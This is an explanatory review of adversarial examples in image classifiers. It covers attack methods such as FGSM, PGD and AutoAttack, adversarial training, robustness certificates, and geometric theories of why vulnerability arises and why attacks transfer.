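# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, why attacks transfer, and what robustness can be guaranteed

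## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples and do very well on ordinary photographs. But for almost any picture that a standard network gets right, a computer can quickly find a change that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the network give a different answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Speech recognizers and malware detectors have the same weakness, though most of the research uses images.

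Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the change. Then

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε,

is an adversarial example if the model gives x' a wrong label while a person would still call it y. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and ‖·‖p is the norm that measures the change. Two norms dominate. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

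A computer cannot check what a person would see in an image, so researchers choose a budget ε small enough that no permitted change should alter what anybody sees. This is a rough substitute for human judgement, because no norm perfectly matches how people judge similarity, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Setting ε too high can also make a result meaningless. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by more than 0.5, every image can be turned the same uniform grey, yet one early paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

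Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ limit, ε = 8/255, lets an attacker change every value by about 3% of the brightness range. Changing them all by the full amount produces a change of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit is only 0.5, but it lets an attacker change a single value by half its range. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

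### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2, that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, which is small when the network favours that label. The method worked on every sample they tried, both on small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on AlexNet, the 2012 photograph classifier.

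Random noise does far less damage than adversarial distortion. A network correctly classified 51% of digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, even though the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial digits with a distortion of about 0.06 always fooled the network they were made for.

More surprisingly, the examples also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half, then trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second. Changes computed against one of the first-half networks caused error rates of 26.2% on the other and 5.9% on the third network. Noise of the same size caused error rates of about 2.5%. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. They did not try to explain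 why the examples transferred.

Transfer can reduce what an attacker needs to know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, and must either query the target and observe its outputs or compute the attack on a surrogate, a model of the attacker's own, from which it may transfer to the target. A threat model specifies whether the attack is white-box or black-box, along with the norm and the budget.

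### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

White-box attacks reuse the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss depends on the weights and moves the weights to lower it. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on the pixels, and moves the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this once, shifting every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

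1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each component, and move each value by a step α in that direction.
3. Pull back to the limit any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and clip values that have left the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then, if computing time allows, start again from another random point and keep whichever run succeeds.

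In symbols, with Π for the pull-back in step 3 and θ for the weights,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ).

The attack procedure has barely changed. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 20 steps of ε/4 each and three restarts.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimize the average loss. Adversarial training picks the weights that minimize the average of the worst loss within the budget:

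min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the altered versions, keeping the original labels, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of a maximum is the gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply and the case for the method is empirical. The worst-case loss fell steadily during training. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

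On CIFAR-10 they trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, about eight points higher. But adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured a conventionally trained network at 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack at the same ε. Black-box attacks harmed the adversarially trained network much less than the white-box attack did. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the surrogate was an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% when the surrogate had ordinary training.

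### Why attacks overestimate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which no change within the budget alters the answer. An attack tries only a few dozen or a few thousand of an effectively unlimited number of changes. One success proves that the input is not robust, but an adversarial example may still exist if every attempt fails. Because the evaluation counts an input as robust whenever the attack fails, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For example, the same network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

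Testing a defence with an attack can overestimate robustness by far more than a few points, because the defence can stop the attack from working without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, an early example, trains a network at a high "temperature", dividing the scores by a constant such as 100 before turning them into probabilities, and then drops the division when the network is in use. Its inventors reported that attack success fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the training had only made the scores about 100 times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the earlier attacks, which relied on that gradient, failed. An attack that used the scores directly succeeded on 100% of images.

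In a second paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) also defeated ten methods that try to flag adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. One method used a second network as a detector. On MNIST, it caught 98% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker included the detector in the attack's loss function, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than against an undefended network.

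The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker, for one of three reasons:

- Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. The attack runs the real function forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 50% to 0%.
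- Others add randomness, such as resizing and padding each image by random amounts, so that a gradient from one draw misleads. Averaging over many draws fixes this. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.
- Others run the input through a long chain of computation in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to "purify" each image, went from 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. They also listed symptoms of useless gradients, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget that still fails on some images. The absence of these symptoms does not rule out useless gradients, though many later papers assumed it did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022)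 argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

The field lacked a test that did not depend on the diligence of the people proposing the defence. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the network's scores by a positive constant does not change its answers, but it can make this gradient vanish and so disable the attack. Their replacement loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the constant cancels. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with each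 loss, along with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change and a black-box attack that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the settings are the same for every model.

When tested with AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models had lower accuracy under attack than their own papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

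Croce and Hein proposed the suite as a minimum test, which seems right because a fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence. It remains a standard test in 2026, but the old mistakes recur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that networks that read paper ballots had gradients of exactly zero because of floating-point rounding, much as distilled networks did in 2016. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. It held up against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed against attacks that did not. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, rates the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

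### Certificates

Instead of searching for adversarial examples, researchers can try to prove that there are none. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that no change to one input within a stated budget alters one model's answer. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented their guarantees as the first of this kind for individual inputs.

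The simplest certificate needs two quantities. One is the margin m(x), the score of the winning class minus the highest score among the others. The answer stays the same for as long as the margin is positive. The other is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a function can change. The margin has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

|m(x) − m(x')| ≤ L ‖x − x'‖.

Put x' = x + δ. The margin can then fall by at most L‖δ‖, so

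m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m(x)/L. No change shorter than m/L can alter the answer. If the correct class leads by 3 and L is 2, the input is safe from every change shorter than 1.5, including those that no attack has yet tried. Once L is known, the certificate costs one run of the network.

Published versions often include an extra factor. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores. If that list moves a given ℓ2 distance, the gap between the top score and another shrinks most when the top score falls and the other rises by equal amounts. The gap then shrinks by √2 times the distance, so the safe radius is m/(√2·L). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the theorem for general p-norms.

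The difficulty lies in L, the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid constant for the whole network, but it can be too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer constants for AlexNet and observed that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear", but their eight figures, from 2.75 to 11 per layer, multiply to roughly 790,000. With that constant, even a lead of 10 would certify a change of only about 0.00001, far less than one brightness step in one pixel. The product is so large because it is calculated as if every layer amplified the same disturbance as much as it possibly can. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a tighter layer-by-layer bound, but on a small, conventionally trained network they estimated that it was still about 40 times the true constant. A better calculation is not enough, since ordinary training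 does nothing to keep the true constant low or the margins wide. A more successful approach, described by Brau, Piras and colleagues in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1 and train for wide margins. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

A certificate proves that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. This is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because some robust inputs will lack a certificate, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, trained with certification in mind, had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96%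 under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between those figures.

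## The linear explanation, in which small changes to every pixel add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers had previously suspected the non-linearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny, improbable pockets spread throughout the space of images, as the rational numbers are spread among the reals. A test image would almost never land in a pocket but would always have one nearby, and only a very irregular function could behave like this.

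### The shift in a linear score

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input, and its answer depends on the sign of the score. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score shifts by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. When no input may move by more than ε, each product is largest if ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The most effective change is therefore η = ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

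w·η = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

If each of a linear model's n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear model gives each one a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker changes each input by ε = 8/255. Each change moves the score by less than 0.002, but if the attacker chooses the signs so that all the contributions add up, the total is 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 4.8 can turn 92% confidence in one class into 92% confidence in the other, while a shift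 of 0.09 would lower it only to 91%. This is why random noise does so much less harm than an adversarial change of the same size.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts, such as ReLU units, because these are easy to train. If the loss L is close to linear around x, then

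L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η · ∇ₓL.

This is the same problem as before, with the gradient in place of w, so the solution has the same form:

η = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation, and for logistic regression it finds exactly the worst change within the budget.

The best-known example is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network GoogLeNet classified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

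The method also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, preprocessed so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1. Both maxout networks gave their wrong answers with about 97% confidence.

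The frequent success of a single step is indirect evidence for the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the account more directly by tracking a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved a digit further along the attack direction. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. A network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond only near a stored centre and are far from linear, still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with similar resistance, but could not train them to fit even their training data well.

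### Why the same change fools other models

A change computed on one model can raise another model's loss even if it doesn't exactly match the second model's gradient. To first order, η · ∇ₓL for the second model only has to be positive and large enough to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, because any method that generalizes must find similar patterns in different samples of data. If so, a change aligned with one model's weights will be roughly aligned with another's. Later researchers tested this by comparing the models' gradients directly.

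"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared models' wrong answers by attacking a maxout network and giving the altered digits to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%, far above the 11% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. When the RBF network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they agreed 53.6% of the time, from which the paper concluded that even the RBF network behaves partly linearly. But some digits may be easier to mistake for each other, whatever the model. The paper acknowledged that its hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

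### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument considers the shift without the score that it has to overcome. The smallest ε that brings a linear classifier to its boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Adding inputs increases the denominator, but it can increase the numerator just as fast. Researchers tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and training a linear classifier at each size. The ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's side length, so the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

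They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave all 5,000 pixels on the right a weight near 1. Changing each of those pixels by ε shifts the score by 5,000ε, but the scores for a black half and a white half differ by 5,000. The attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and by then a person would also hesitate between the classes.

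So linearity and high dimension are not enough to explain adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If the data barely vary in some direction, a classifier can give that direction a large weight without changing its answers on ordinary images. But the large weight tilts the decision boundary so that it lies close to the data, and an attacker can then push an image across it with a small change in that direction.

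They measured the tilt as the angle δ between w and the line joining the averages of the two classes. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes midway between them, each average lies (D/2) cos δ from the boundary, a distance that approaches zero as δ approaches 90°. Tilting the boundary can have little effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, where the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights kept the tilt small, while a weak one allowed overfitting and strong adversarial examples.

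The objection shows that not every linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable. The arithmetic still holds, since many small changes that add up along w can still move an input across a tilted boundary. Tilting also gives a reason for the weights to be large compared with the scores. It may be relevant to defences too, as *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

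### Theorems about random weights

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, which every network has before training. The theorems describe a network with one output, f(x), whose sign is the network's answer, and how far x has to move to flip that sign.

Suppose a linear model computes the score f(x) = w·x, where the input x has d entries and length √d, and each weight is drawn at random with variance 1/d. The score is then typically about 1 in size, and its gradient, w, has length about 1. Moving x a distance of about 1 in the direction that pushes the score toward zero is enough to flip its sign. For d = 3,072, that distance is less than 2% of the length of x.

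The same reasoning works for a non-linear network if its gradient hardly changes during the step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved the result for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth units, their argument rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is of order 1, or smaller.
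2. The gradient at x has length of order 1.
3. Moving x by a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The third fact implies that the gradient changes negligibly over a step of constant length when d is large, so the output changes almost linearly and crosses zero. The gradient is stable because a step in a fixed direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the hidden units' random weight vectors. The step changes a typical unit's input by only about 1/√d, which is too little to alter the unit's behaviour much. ReLU units need a separate proof because their slope jumps at zero, but few of their inputs cross zero during the step.

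*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had proved the first theorem of this kind, for networks whose layers shrink rapidly. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity just along the gradient instead of in every direction around x.

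Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that these networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof used the geometry of rotations instead of linearity and gave no way to find the examples. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that one gradient step finds adversarial examples at essentially the shortest possible distance from the original input.

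| Theorem | Networks | Main condition on width | What finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
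| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, nearly any type of unit | No upper limit | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU, fixed depth | No upper limit | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth | Layers do not widen much | One gradient step |

The limit on depth matters because, as Bartlett and colleagues also proved, a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost constant, and then no nearby input changes the output's sign.

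A larger limitation is that all these theorems concern random networks, which have not learned to classify anything, so a change of sign is not yet a mistake. Training ties the weights to the data, and can increase both the scores and the gradients. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In one small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. With images scaled to a length of 28, gradient descent flipped most of the 1,000 answers they tested by moving each image at most a few units. The theorem predicts distances of this scale, but the task was easy and the networks were small.

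### Input dimension and tests of linearity

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the original estimate of how vulnerability grows with image size. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The original estimate, εmn, grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays fixed. In practice, engineers initialize a unit with smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that signals keep the same scale from layer to layer. The typical weight shrinks like 1/√n, so the sum of n such terms grows like √n. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples n and therefore doubles the effect of the same ε.

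They proved this for almost all standard feedforward architectures before training. In experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but faded when they penalized large gradients strongly enough. This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's results on enlarged digits. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image are nearly copies of each other, and a regularized linear classifier can exploit that by giving them similar weights, but a network with random initial weights does not.

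Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggested that away from its training data, a network may revert to gradients like those it had before training. This remains a conjecture, but if it is true, the random-weight theorems would be more relevant to trained networks than their assumptions suggest.

Tests of local linearity have had mixed results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage attacks did. But the match cannot extend very far from the image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32, presumably on the 0–255 scale. If the networks had stayed linear over that range,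 a step sixteen times as long should have caused many more errors.

Adversarial training can make the one-step approximation worse. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on fast-gradient examples, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but later work showed that networks trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks. They can also resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes to gradients that mislead the attacker. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experimental evidence as showing that deep networks are linear only locally. Salvatore and colleagues list both local linearity and boundary tilting among the proposed explanations, but still describe the geometric reasons for adversarial examples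 as mysterious.

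## Distance to the nearest error in high-dimensional space

The linear explanation attributes adversarial examples to the kind of function a network computes, but another group of explanations attributes them to the space the inputs occupy. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a region can contain a tiny share of all inputs and still lie close to nearly every one of them. If a network's errors form such a region, an attacker can cause an error by making a small change to nearly any input.

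### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn at random from one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point came from. Comparing the point's distance from the origin with a threshold such as 1.15 always gives the right answer.

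The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its own sphere and its correct label cannot change. The attack still found errors, which on the inner sphere lay an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. Two random points on that sphere are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

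A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If one lies outside that range, the ellipsoid cuts through one of the spheres along that axis. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. With a million training points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can push the point towards a single bad axis, where nothing cancels. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect boundary, adversarial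 examples reappeared after 1,000 steps of training, because the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

### Spherical caps and concentration of measure

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the unit sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, the average distance from the other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a spherical cap. A cap contains every point whose first coordinate exceeds some height h.

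The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size. Across the sphere, each coordinate is almost exactly normally distributed with that standard deviation. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts at h = 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.10 from the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer on average.

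For an error set of probability μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The limit rises very slowly as errors become rarer. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23.

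This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, most points lie close to any set of moderate probability. Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with 60 trained networks, covering three architectures and five training set sizes. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as the quadratic network. On this problem, architecture made little difference, and increasing the distance required making far fewer errors.

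The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the same problem from the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. A small change to a point does not alter its links.

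### Three general theorems

Three other papers from 2018 extended the argument beyond spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) made the fewest assumptions about the shape of the space. It used the concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

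The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of these inputs. The errors take up more than α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of one of these inputs, contrary to the assumption. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and by the definition of α again, all but a share α(b₂) lie within b + b₂ of one.

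For a sphere, a Gaussian distribution and many other standard spaces, α shrinks exponentially with b²n when the typical input has length about 1, so a change of order 1/√n is enough to reach an error. If the input is a list of n independent entries, an attacker needs to replace only about √n of them. The theorem assumes that the inputs are concentrated in this sense and that errors are not exponentially rare, so, like the limit for spheres, it does not cover a perfect classifier.

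In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They made two assumptions: the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, and the probability density of that class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

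1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

in the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 reaches more than 99% of it. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart. The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks on the cube, and at the usual limit of 8/255 it is of no practical use.

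Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator g produces the images from d independent Gaussian numbers. The generator is smooth, with Lipschitz constant L, and the classifier gives no single answer to more than half of the images. The share of images that lie within a distance η of another generated image with a different answer is then at least

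1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a distance of 2L is small relative to that length when d is large and the generator is smooth. By the same argument, a single change can fool two classifiers at once if they rarely disagree.

The theorems of Shafahi and Fawzi count any nearby change in a classifier's answer, even a correct one, so they cover perfect classifiers too. This makes them more general, but they establish less about mistakes. If the boundary between two true classes runs close to most images, a perfect classifier must change its answer there.

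### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

These two theorems also apply to human vision, because people sort images into classes too. If photographs met the assumptions with a small ε, a slight change to most of them would be enough to make people classify them differently. Yet the changes that fool networks generally do not fool people. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence against the view that no robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues similarly concluded that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images. The exact robustness of human vision is unknown, since people do make mistakes and nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. But if it is much better than the theorems would allow, one of their assumptions must be false.

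The most doubtful assumption is the limit on density. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, and a random point in it looks like static. If a class filled a smaller cube, half as wide in each of the 3,072 directions, U would be 2³⁰⁷². Shafahi's formula would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 26, more than the typical distance between two random points.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. If inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier stays correct under every ℓ2 change of size up to ε on all but a fraction δ of them, then at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε). Here n is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns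 to that class. The bound holds because safe inputs must lie at least ε inside the region for their class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, shrinking a ball from radius 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

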